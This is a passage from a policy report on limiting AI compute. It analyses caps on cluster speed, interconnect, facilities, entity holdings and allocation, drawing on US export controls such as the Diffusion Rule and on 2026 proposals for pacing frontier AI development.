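The same plan has a separate rule for training clusters. Chips in a fast-linked cluster that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would also receive data about their use. Reaching that speed takes about 1,000 H100s. Aguirre equates it with about 100 B200s, which seems to assume lower-precision arithmetic, since it would take more than 400 at 16-bit precision. A cluster at exactly this speed would need 116 days at full use to reach 10^25 operations, the total at which developers must report a training run, so the two thresholds are consistent. Neither one caps the size of a training facility.

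Keep the Future Human proposes caps on both total computation and speed, but the rationale it gives beside them concerns only the total, as a measurable proxy for capability. The closest it comes to a reason for the speed cap is a thought experiment elsewhere in the essay. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a large company in which everyone else works at 100 times normal speed. The executive could not follow what the staff were doing, let alone direct them. A speed cap might prevent AI systems from running too fast for people to supervise, a danger that the size of the training run does not measure.

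By that standard, 10^20 FLOP/s is a generous limit. In a September 2024 version of *Close the Gates*, Aguirre used an example limit of 10^16 FLOP/s, ten thousand times lower. He estimated that the original GPT-4 took about 560 trillion operations to produce a token and that keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second. GPT-4 would therefore need about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s to match human pace, so the older limit would have held a model like it to about two and a half times that pace. The newer limit would allow about 25,000 copies at human pace, or 250 working 100 times faster, and an executive with 250 such employees would face the problem in the thought experiment.

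A much larger model would reach the limit sooner because it needs more operations for each token. The limit would also restrict copies that work together more than copies that work separately, because Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected an output. Copies that exchange results would share one allowance of 10^20 operations per second, while copies that never do would each have their own. A company serving millions of unconnected customers could therefore exceed that speed many times over in total without breaking the limit.

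### How a speed limit becomes a time limit

Rearranging the formula for total compute, and writing S for the peak speed of the whole cluster, gives the length of a training run:

T = C / (S × U)

A run cap limits the number of operations (C), and a facility cap limits the speed (S). Utilization (U) depends on the developer. With S fixed, a run with ten times as many operations takes ten times as long. The table gives the results if developers could use a cluster's full 16-bit speed without interruption.

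| Speed limit on one cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI draft, undeclared clusters) | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (Miotti and colleagues) | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre, if it also covered training) | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

No developer achieves full utilization. At 40 percent utilization, every training time in the table is two and a half times as long, so 10^27 operations would take nearly eight years under the lower FLOP/s limit and about nine and a half months under the higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would cut these times by up to half. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which for an H100 is the same as 16-bit at full speed. On that assumption, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the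 draft's cap.

The limit on undeclared clusters thus supports the run cap. Someone with 16 hidden H100s could easily do a week of training that should have been monitored, but would need a very long time to train a prohibited model from scratch. The margin is much smaller for post-training, because the same chips would reach the draft's cap of 10^23 in 73 days, which is within the usual length of a leading training run. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight H100s, which would double the time to about five months.

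For a company that trains at one site, a speed limit can also be stricter than the cap on training runs. If the company is unwilling to train for more than four months, a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s at 40 percent utilization performs about 4 × 10^25 operations, or 4 percent of the 10^27 cap that Miotti and colleagues propose. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the total is 4 × 10^26, still less than half of the cap.

The delay also gets shorter as methods improve. Suppose a developer wants the capability that 10^27 operations would produce today, and is limited to 10^19 FLOP/s. A run started now would take 3.2 years at full use. If the developer waited a year and algorithmic progress cut the requirement by two-thirds, the run would take just under 13 months and finish more than a year earlier. *A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.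 Its speed limit could not cause that long a delay by itself, so the plan depends on its run cap and on institutions that can keep both limits up to date.

The limit also doesn't stop a company from training many models. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would fill about 17 sites of 10^20 FLOP/s, or 172 sites of 10^19 FLOP/s. Each site could train a different model at the same time.

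A fixed limit on computing speed becomes harder to administer as chips get faster. Aguirre notes that it applies to smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, and might eventually apply to individual processors. The limit would still permit the same amount of computing, but regulators would have to deal with more and more owners.

### Slow links and fixed sets of chips

Developers need fast links for training because thousands of chips have to keep adjusting a single model. They often divide the training data among groups of chips, and each group holds a copy of the model. After every batch, each group calculates an adjustment to each parameter, called a gradient. The groups then combine their gradients so that all the copies stay identical.

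The gradients for Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so sending them once over a 25 Gbit/s link takes 4.3 minutes. A training run with a million such exchanges would take more than eight years for the transfers alone. Inside a server, where H100s can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, the same transfer takes seconds.

Inference requires far less communication with the outside than training. Users send and receive text, and each token takes a few bytes. A group of 128 H100s running the same Llama model at a tenth of the group's peak speed would generate about 15,600 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is half a megabit per second, or one fifty-thousandth of the capacity of a 25 Gbit/s link. A link could therefore be far too slow for training without affecting a text service.

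Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose to use this gap. Operators would divide a data center into fixed sets of chips, for example 128 to a set. Chips within a set would have fast links to one another, but the set's connection to everything else would be just fast enough for the text going in and out. Each set could run a large model, but the sets could not efficiently combine to train one. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with minor modifications to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables and switches but would not have to read anyone's code, which makes the idea attractive to governments that distrust each other.

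The size of the set still matters because a set can train a model by itself. At half of their 8-bit peak, 128 H100s reach 10^24 operations in 91 days, so a set of this size would be too large to leave unmonitored under the MIRI draft's cap. Under a cap of 10^27 it would be harmless, since it would need 250 years to reach the cap. Smaller sets are safer but less useful. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, so storing it alone fills the memory of 25 H100s, and a set of 16 could not run it at that precision.

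Slow links would also hinder some legitimate work. Loading the Llama model into a set through a connection of one megabit per second would take 75 days, so operators would need a supervised way to install new models. A thief copying the model out would face the same delay. Video takes much more bandwidth than text, so a limit designed for chatbots would rule out many video services. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts, which resembles inference and needs less communication than the updates that follow.

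Cables are easy to change, so some proposals would build the limit into the chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes chips with a hardware-enforced "allow-list" of the other chips they may connect to. If the lists of different groups did not overlap, a chip with 127 others on its list could connect only within that group of 128. Alternatively, each pair of chips could need the governor's permission to communicate. *Close the Gates* suggests limiting the number of processors that can communicate at high bandwidth as a first, rough way to restrict how fast a model runs. A more precise method would make the hardware wait a minimum time between successive steps of a large computation.

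Scher and Thiergart discuss a related design in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and controls its connections. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the mechanisms in their report still needed years of research, so a government that wanted link limits soon would have to start by sending inspectors to check the cables between chips.

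### The H800 and the export rules

The United States has already tried limiting interconnect, as part of its export controls on China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of chips that both met a processing-speed threshold and could exchange at least 600 GB of data per second with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore comply by reducing either the processing speed or the data rate.

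For the Chinese market, NVIDIA sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The H800 could exchange only 400 GB per second with other chips, compared with 900 GB per second for the H100, but it was just as fast at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used for AI.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and produced one of the strongest openly available models of its time. Training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 57 days on a cluster of that size. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard on software to keep the chips calculating while data was in transit. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the chips averaged about 30 percent of their 16-bit peak, well within the usual range for large training runs. However, DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips averaged only about 15 percent of their higher 8-bit peak. The H800's slower links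 may have reduced efficiency, but they did not prevent a run of that size.

In October 2023, before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the Commerce Department dropped the test for links and based the controls on TPP and on performance relative to chip size. The H800's TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the new limit of 4,800, so exports of it to China now needed a licence. A manufacturer could no longer keep a fast chip outside the controls by slowing its connections.

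DeepSeek's experience is strong evidence that a mild limit on links would be ineffective, but only weak evidence that a severe one would be. The H800's 400 GB per second equals 3,200 Gbit/s, or 128 times the figure in the MIRI draft, and the connection around a fixed set of chips would be thousands of times slower again. The export rule also applied to each chip and did not limit how many a customer could connect. DeepSeek could compensate for slower links with software because the gap was a little over twofold. The transfer times for Llama suggest that a gap of several thousandfold would be much harder to overcome with the same methods.

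### Where one facility ends

Every version of this cap depends on what counts as one facility, and large companies already train across more than one building. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centers joined by its own network. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same jobs. The companies did this for commercial reasons, since it is hard to find enough electricity for a very large cluster in one place.

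Epoch AI has outlined a design for a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across about two dozen sites. If the sites were equal, each would draw a little over 400 megawatts. A cap of 500 megawatts per site would allow all of them, even though the whole run would draw 20 times that much.

A definition based on address therefore misses the largest commercial projects. Defining a facility by its network links would include them, but it would also include much else. Google's data centers routinely exchange far more than 25 Gbit/s, so its worldwide fleet could count as one cluster under the MIRI draft's connection test. This does little harm in the draft, where the consequence is monitoring that would apply to each large site anyway. But under a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same definition would forbid any large cloud company from connecting its data centers. The facility cap would unintentionally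 become an entity cap that applies only to companies with good networks.

Lawmakers could instead define a facility by the work it does, and count chips together while they train the same model. This definition comes closest to the purpose of the cap. It would treat the sites in Epoch AI's design as one facility during the run and as two dozen facilities afterwards. But to measure a facility, inspectors would have to know what its chips were computing, because looking at buildings and cables would no longer be enough. A regulator with that information could apply a cap on training runs directly.

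A cap on facilities also needs a rule for buildings that several companies share. Suppose ten companies each rent space for 20,000 H100s in one data center and keep their networks separate. The building holds 200,000 chips, about twice what a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows, although no tenant has more than a fifth of the permitted speed. If the law defined a facility by its address, the landlord would be in breach. Defining it by network would permit the building, but the tenants' chips could become one illegal cluster if someone joined the networks. A workable law would probably need to make the building's owner responsible for its wiring and each tenant responsible for how it uses its chips.

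Spreading a training run over many small sites weakens a facility cap, whichever definition the law adopts. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should focus on tracking chips and treat data centers as a secondary target. They add that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small sites, which would remove much of the convenience of regulating facilities.

### A moratorium on new data centers

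Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers in the United States. Their bill would restrict new construction but not existing sites, whereas a facility cap applies the same maximum to old and new sites.

The difference between a cap and a moratorium matters most for the largest facilities. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the owner of an existing site with 300,000 H100s would have to remove or disconnect about two-thirds of them. Under a moratorium, the site could continue as before, but a newcomer could not build one even a tenth as large. A moratorium also leaves training runs at existing sites unrestricted, so an existing cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations every month at 40 percent utilization.

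Computing speed could still rise under a freeze on new buildings. Unless the law also restricts upgrades, owners can replace old chips with faster ones. A site that switched from H100s to B200s within the same power supply would gain roughly 60 percent in 16-bit speed. Companies could also build abroad, where an American moratorium would not apply.

A moratorium on new construction is nevertheless much easier to enforce than the other limits on facilities. Officials can see a construction site, and they do not have to measure chip speeds, trace network links or decide where a training run begins. A moratorium would mainly hurt companies that have not yet built, by making it harder for them to catch up with the five firms that already own most of the world's AI compute.

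## A ceiling on the compute one organization holds

An entity cap limits the total compute one organization owns or controls, wherever the chips are. The organization may divide its allowance among any number of sites and training runs. The cap first restricts the companies that a moratorium on construction would protect. Lawmakers have to decide whether to set the limit as an amount or as a share, and which organization each chip counts toward. The second decision is much harder because the companies that train the strongest models mostly rent their chips from other companies.

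### A fixed amount or a share

A law could cap each organization's holdings at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or at 10 percent of the world's AI compute. At the start of 2026 the two limits were nearly the same, because the world total had just passed 15 million, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The percentage limit would soon exceed the fixed one if the total kept growing. The table assumes, for illustration, that the total doubles every year.

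| Years from now | World total | A cap of 1.5 million, as a share of the world | A cap of 10 percent, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 10% | 1.5 million |
| 1 | 30 million | 5% | 3 million |
| 2 | 60 million | 2.5% | 6 million |
| 3 | 120 million | 1.25% | 12 million |

The fixed cap becomes stricter relative to the world's total compute. After three years, that total would have to be split among at least 80 organizations, while ten would still be enough under the 10 percent cap. But an organization at the fixed cap could still do more with the same number of chips. If algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year, 1.5 million chips in three years will do work that would take about 40 million today. Under the 10 percent cap, an organization would benefit from the same progress and could also hold eight times as many chips.

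Barnett's "hardware cap" sets a fixed limit on an actor's combined computing speed. A limit on the number of chips would loosen with every upgrade to faster chips, as it would for a single site. According to The Decoder, NVIDIA already earns most of its AI revenue from the B300, a much newer chip than the H100.

A share cap makes each organization's allowance depend on everyone else's holdings. If the cap is a share s and all other organizations together hold R, the most one organization can hold is

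R × s / (1 − s)

A 10 percent cap would let an organization hold one chip for every nine that others hold. An organization at the limit could therefore break the law without buying anything, if its rivals retired old chips. An organization over the limit, with 3 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, could comply by selling 1.5 million. If it scrapped chips instead, it would have to scrap about 1.67 million, because scrapping also lowers the world total.

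A cap set as a share of the world's compute also requires a reliable estimate of the total. Epoch AI bases its figure on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Its 90 percent interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 8 to 15 percent of a total of 15 million, so a regulator with only these data could not tell whether OpenAI was within a 10 percent cap. A share cap requires accurate counts from every large owner in the world, including those in countries that don't want to take part, while a cap set at a fixed amount requires them only from organizations near the limit.

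A ceiling set as a share of a national total would not require foreign data, but it would produce odd results. With a 10 percent ceiling, no organization in a country with 30,000 H100s could hold more than 3,000, so nobody could build a large site there. A company in a country with far more chips could hold hundreds of thousands, and its chips abroad would not count.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest legal example is the AI Diffusion Rule, an American export regulation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and set quotas for countries and companies.

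The bureau explained in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, but could also bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". A White House fact sheet from the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added the economic aim of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The government wanted to control where the chips went and who could use them, not to keep American companies small.

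BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips in unlimited quantities for use there. BIS would by default refuse exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies whose parent is based there. The rule set quotas for everywhere else, stated in TPP, the measure of speed on which an H100 scores 15,824.

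| Who | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One country outside the other two groups, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| One buyer there, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

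The country quota was a hard limit. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its quota, then follow a "policy of denial". A country could double its quota to roughly 100,000 high-end GPUs by giving the United States certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The quota was a fixed total of computing performance for three years, so a country that bought B200s would have reached the undoubled quota with fewer than 25,000 chips.

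The limit on an approved company, or "national validated end user", applied to its compute in each country, not to its total. By 2027 one such company could have installed more than six times as much compute in a country as that country's basic quota, and its chips did not count towards the quota. It needed a separate approval for each country, but each approval came with a new allowance, so a company approved in ten countries could have held 3.2 million H100s.

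Companies based in the United States or the partner countries could apply to become "universal validated end users". BIS let these companies place no more than 25 percent of their AI compute outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could put 250,000 of them outside the group, including up to 70,000 in India, for example. Because the limits were shares of the company's own compute, it could double both figures if it doubled its total.

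The rule set no limit on American companies that kept their chips in the United States, but it is still a useful precedent for an entity cap because BIS had to solve many of the same drafting problems. The rule counted installed chips instead of yearly purchases, subtracted those that a company lost, broke or resold, and required approved companies to report twice a year on the chips of all their parents and subsidiaries.

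No exporter ever had to comply with the quotas. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

### What came after it

No single rule has taken its place. The Commerce Department drafted a new worldwide licensing scheme but withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The draft would have replaced country quotas with conditions that grew stricter with the size of a purchase. Republic World (2026), citing a document that Reuters had seen, reported that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments.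 For 200,000 or more, the department was considering whether to require security guarantees or investment in American data centers. The reported terms included no maximum on the number of chips a firm could buy.

The rules that BIS did adopt mostly concern China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, the bureau reviews exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. One condition is that the total speed of the chips of any given model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total sent to customers in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, and the limit would rise with every further American sale. The limit applies by country and chip model, so a single Chinese company could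 in principle buy the whole amount.

In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to rented compute. Chinese companies had been able to remotely use advanced chips that exporters could not ship to China, as McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or another embargoed country, or that have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The same rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the administration had decided not to enforce it.

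The new threshold triggers a licence requirement and counts compute by data center, not by customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate data centers, 7,000 in all, without pushing any site over the threshold by itself. Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 each at the same site would probably cross it together. BIS does combine "linked data centers", which are sites networked by their operators to share resources and balance work as a single whole, but this adds up an operator's sites, not a customer's contracts. To turn this rule into an entity cap, BIS would have to track each customer's compute across cloud companies.

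None of these measures limits how much compute an American company may own or rent in the United States.

### Owners and tenants

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and becoming more so. The same five firms owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each firm's share were capped at 10 percent, the five could together keep at most 50 percent and would have to give up at least 21 percent of the world total.

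OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's explorer, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers the large cloud companies, but the only other frontier developer it lists as an owner is xAI.

A 10 percent cap would therefore affect different companies depending on what lawmakers counted. If they counted the compute a company uses, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, close to 12 percent of 15 million, would put it over the limit, while Anthropic's 1.19 million would not. If they counted the compute a company owns, both developers would be far below the limit and could rent as much compute as they could afford.

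The opposite problem arises at Google, which owns a great deal of compute that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use. Epoch AI points out that Google rents much of this compute to other firms or assigns it to other parts of its business. A count of Google's chips therefore overstates what Google DeepMind can train with, and one of the laboratory's main competitors uses some of those chips.

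These figures are good enough for comparing companies but not for enforcing a law. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. It also cautions that chips differ in memory and software, so equal numbers of H100-equivalents can do unequal amounts of work. The conversion is most accurate for training, so a company that mainly runs models could get more out of the same legal allowance by choosing chips with faster memory.

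### One cloud contract under three rules

Suppose a cloud company owns a million H100s. It uses 250,000 in its own AI laboratory and rents 350,000 by the hour to thousands of small customers. A developer has exclusive use of the remaining 400,000 under a five-year contract. The developer also owns 200,000 chips, and on average it uses 70 percent of all the chips available to it. The law caps each entity at 500,000 H100s.

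| What the law counts | Cloud company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | 1,000,000 (over) | 200,000 (within) |
| Chips on which it has the right to decide what runs | 600,000 (over) | 600,000 (over) |
| Chips busy with its own work, averaged over a month | 250,000 (within) | 420,000 (within) |

A rule based on ownership is the easiest to administer, because inspectors can check sales records and contracts, but it is also the easiest to avoid. A cloud company that owned more chips than the ceiling allowed could sell the excess to a pension fund and lease them back the same day. It would then comply, even though the chips would stay where they were and the same people would run the same work on them. A developer that rents all its chips wouldn't have to do anything, since the rule wouldn't limit how many it could rent.

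A rule based on control comes closer to the purpose of the cap, but "control" must be defined carefully. If it means the ability to physically switch off the chips, the cloud company controls all million, and the results are the same as for ownership. In the table, control instead means the right to decide what runs, so the 400,000 chips count toward the developer's total. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count chips that a developer has an option to use. If the developer had the right to use another 300,000 chips at a week's notice, it would gain most of the benefit of holding them, and a sensible rule would probably count them.

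A rule based on use measures what each company does, and both companies pass. But the developer could run all 600,000 chips at full load for a week and keep its average under the cap by idling some of them for the rest of the month. A cap on peak use would prevent this but would be hard to plan for, since customer demand can jump overnight. Lawmakers would also have to decide whose use counts when a bank sends questions to the developer's model, because the developer operates the chips but the bank gets the answers. If they counted that compute as the bank's, the developer could serve any number of customers without using up its own allowance.

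The surest way to prevent evasion is to count each chip against everyone who owns, controls or uses it. The 400,000 rented chips would then count against both companies and put both over the limit. Double counting causes no problem under a fixed cap. Under a share cap, the organizations' shares could add up to more than 100 percent, but the rule would still work if the world total counted each chip once. But a cloud company with no AI laboratory of its own would reach the limit just by hosting other people's work. To exempt such companies, lawmakers would need a test for when an owner has really given up control.

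BIS faced the same choice in the Diffusion Rule and used a different test for each purpose. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), BIS recognized that one party may own a data center, another the chips in it and a third the right to use them. For the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits, BIS counted the chips a company owned. For security, it looked at who operated the chips, so a company hired to run an approved owner's chips needed its own approval. For training, it looked at the customer, and barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models for customers based outside the United States and the partner countries. Approved companies could still rent those customers chips for inference or sell them access to a finished model.

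The November 2026 rule relies even more heavily on the customer's identity. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using remote arrangements in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The bureau's experience suggests that a cap on ownership alone would not last long, because companies would switch to renting compute.

### Subsidiaries, investors, joint ventures and states

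If each subsidiary had its own allowance, a company could escape the cap by founding another. American export controls deal with this by tracing a buyer to its ultimate parent. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is based. It adds that the rules may have let such subsidiaries buy chips without a licence for about 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed this. An entity cap would need very explicit wording to avoid similar doubt about subsidiaries.

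Tracing companies to a parent can miss groups under common control. One person might own two AI companies directly, so neither is the other's parent. A developer might also split into two firms that keep sharing models, staff and research. A cap could treat firms as one organization if they have the same controlling owner or pool their compute, but regulators would then have to examine contracts as well as share registers.

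Minority investors are harder to classify. Suppose the cloud company in the example bought 30 percent of the developer, which controls 600,000 chips. A proportional rule would add 180,000 chips to the cloud company's total. A rule that counted only majority stakes would add none, while one that started at 25 percent would add all 600,000. A threshold also gives investors a reason to keep their stakes just below it. A company can also gain influence through a board seat, a large loan or an exclusive supply contract, so even the proportional rule is only a rough measure of influence.

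The Diffusion Rule shows how closely a government may want to watch investors. Approved companies had to report every stake held by an investor from an embargoed country, unless it was below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. They had to add together the stakes of investors acting in concert. The rule only required disclosure, so BIS did not have to decide how many chips to count for a 2 percent stake, as it would under a cap.

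Joint ventures raise a similar problem. Two companies that had each reached a limit of 500,000 chips could gain another 500,000 between them by setting up a jointly owned company, if the law treated it as a separate organization. Counting half of the venture's chips toward each partner's limit would close this loophole, but that might still be too lenient if either partner could use all the chips when the other didn't need them. The Diffusion Rule required companies that would own and operate a site together to apply jointly, so BIS would at least know who was involved.

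A state can hold compute through ministries, armed forces and state-owned companies. Three state-owned cloud companies with 400,000 chips each would be within the cap if the law treated them separately, but they would hold 1.2 million if it treated them as parts of one government. In its disclosure rule for investors, BIS combined the stakes of all the bodies that an embargoed country's government controlled. Counting only public bodies would leave out private chips, which many governments can requisition in an emergency. A national law might also exempt the government that passed it. An international agreement could instead cap each state's total, similar to the Diffusion Rule's country quotas.

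### Overseeing the developer without capping it

A law can single out large organizations without limiting their size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. They propose oversight, not a cap, so a developer that met the law's requirements could keep buying or renting chips indefinitely.

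One good reason to regulate the organization is that much of what makes AI development safe or dangerous happens outside any one model's training run, such as how a company protects its models from theft and what it lets them do internally before release. Judging by Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the final training runs of released models may take only about a tenth of a developer's research compute. A law that covers the organization can also cover the rest. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide where one run ends and the next begins, because a company that trained a chain of models just below a threshold would still be a large developer.

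Changes in training methods strengthen this argument. Caputo (2025) argued that the era of improving models mainly through larger pre-training runs was ending, which would weaken any regulation that assumes it will continue. The gains from reasoning training partly support this claim. A company's size is a more stable basis for regulation, because a frontier developer will probably need a lot of compute whichever method it uses.

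The case for regulating by model is that it follows the hazard more closely. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that a high compute threshold also exempts smaller developers automatically, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

A law that covers only large organizations would miss a specialized biological model trained on a hundred H100s, because no plausible definition of a large developer would include the company that trained it. A law based only on size might also burden a large company whose models are harmless.

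The Center for Data Innovation would define frontier models by capability instead. It wants Congress to direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition that changes over time and covers the capabilities relevant to the risks in question. The EU's AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A capability test would catch a dangerous model from a small company, but regulators could apply it with confidence only after someone had built and tested the model. Regulators could also combine the approaches by supervising large developers as organizations and reviewing any small developer's model that crossed a lower, specialized threshold.

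A self-regulatory body that every frontier developer must join could oversee organizations. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or the body's rules to stifle the industry. The article proposes addressing these concerns by carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency. The risk of capture seems especially serious here because the members would include the few companies with the most compute and expertise.

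An entity cap would need some of the same groundwork as a law that oversees developers as organizations. Regulators enforcing such a law would already have a legal definition of a developer, a list of its affiliates and perhaps a record of its chips. But mistakes near the threshold would do more harm under a cap. If a regulator wrongly attributed 50,000 rented chips to a developer, the developer might have to file some unnecessary reports under an oversight law, but might have to cancel a contract worth billions of dollars under a cap.

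### Runs that fit within the allowance

An entity cap does not restrict what an organization does with the chips it is allowed to hold. With 500,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a developer could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, which is more than any of the four proposed run caps would allow.

Lowering the entity cap still leaves room for large training runs. No large cloud company could operate under a cap of 3,250 H100s, yet that many chips can complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days, and about 800 could do it in a year. Even the smallest figures in the American export rules would allow substantial runs. The 1,700 H100s that a foreign buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule would take 17 days to reach 10^24 operations, the cap in the MIRI draft. With about 760 H100s, the threshold in the rule on remote access, a company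 could train a model with as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months.

Regulators also can't infer an organization's plans from its total compute. Two companies with 500,000 chips each could both comply with the cap, even if one used them to answer customers' questions with a model that regulators have already tested and the other used them to train a model far more capable than any before it.

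## A ceiling on the compute an organization spends on stronger models

An allocation cap limits the share of its compute that an organization can spend on research into stronger models, but not the total it holds. If the law allowed 15 percent, a company with 500,000 chips could use 75,000 of them for that research. A company that used its chips only to answer customers' questions would already comply. One that used all its chips to build a stronger model would have to move most of them to other work.

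Proposals for such a cap come from a 2026 debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of stronger AI. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for pacing, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Supporters of a slowdown have not settled on a method. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours a speed limit on AI that improves AI. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based on a model's error in predicting text, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this error does not reflect later reinforcement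 learning.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety work

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published four options for American regulation in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe them as tentative:

- a temporary pause on improving the strongest models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers
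- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (for example 70 percent) and for published safety work (for example 25 percent)
- a limit on the models a company may use to automate its own research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors as the judges

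They would start with the pause, because it is the simplest, and work towards the risk limit, which they consider the best option but the hardest to carry out well. Along the way they would adopt either the minimum shares or the limit on research models, but not both.

The minimum shares amount to a very strict allocation cap. Together they take up 95 percent of a company's compute, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including unpublished research into stronger models. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its 5 percent would be 87,000.

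Under the publication rule, a company can count a project towards the 25 percent safety share if it publishes all the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors therefore don't have to decide whether the project improves safety or capabilities. Lifland and colleagues expect the rule to discourage companies from using the safety share to get ahead, since rivals would see the results, and to make flagrant violations easy to spot. But a published training method can help every developer, so the rule removes one company's advantage but may not slow the field.

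Meeting a minimum share for customers also depends on demand. If customers wanted only half of a company's compute, the company would have to cut its prices or give up chips to meet a 70 percent minimum. A cap on research avoids this problem because the company can leave the surplus idle.

### Logging, classifying, disclosing and verifying

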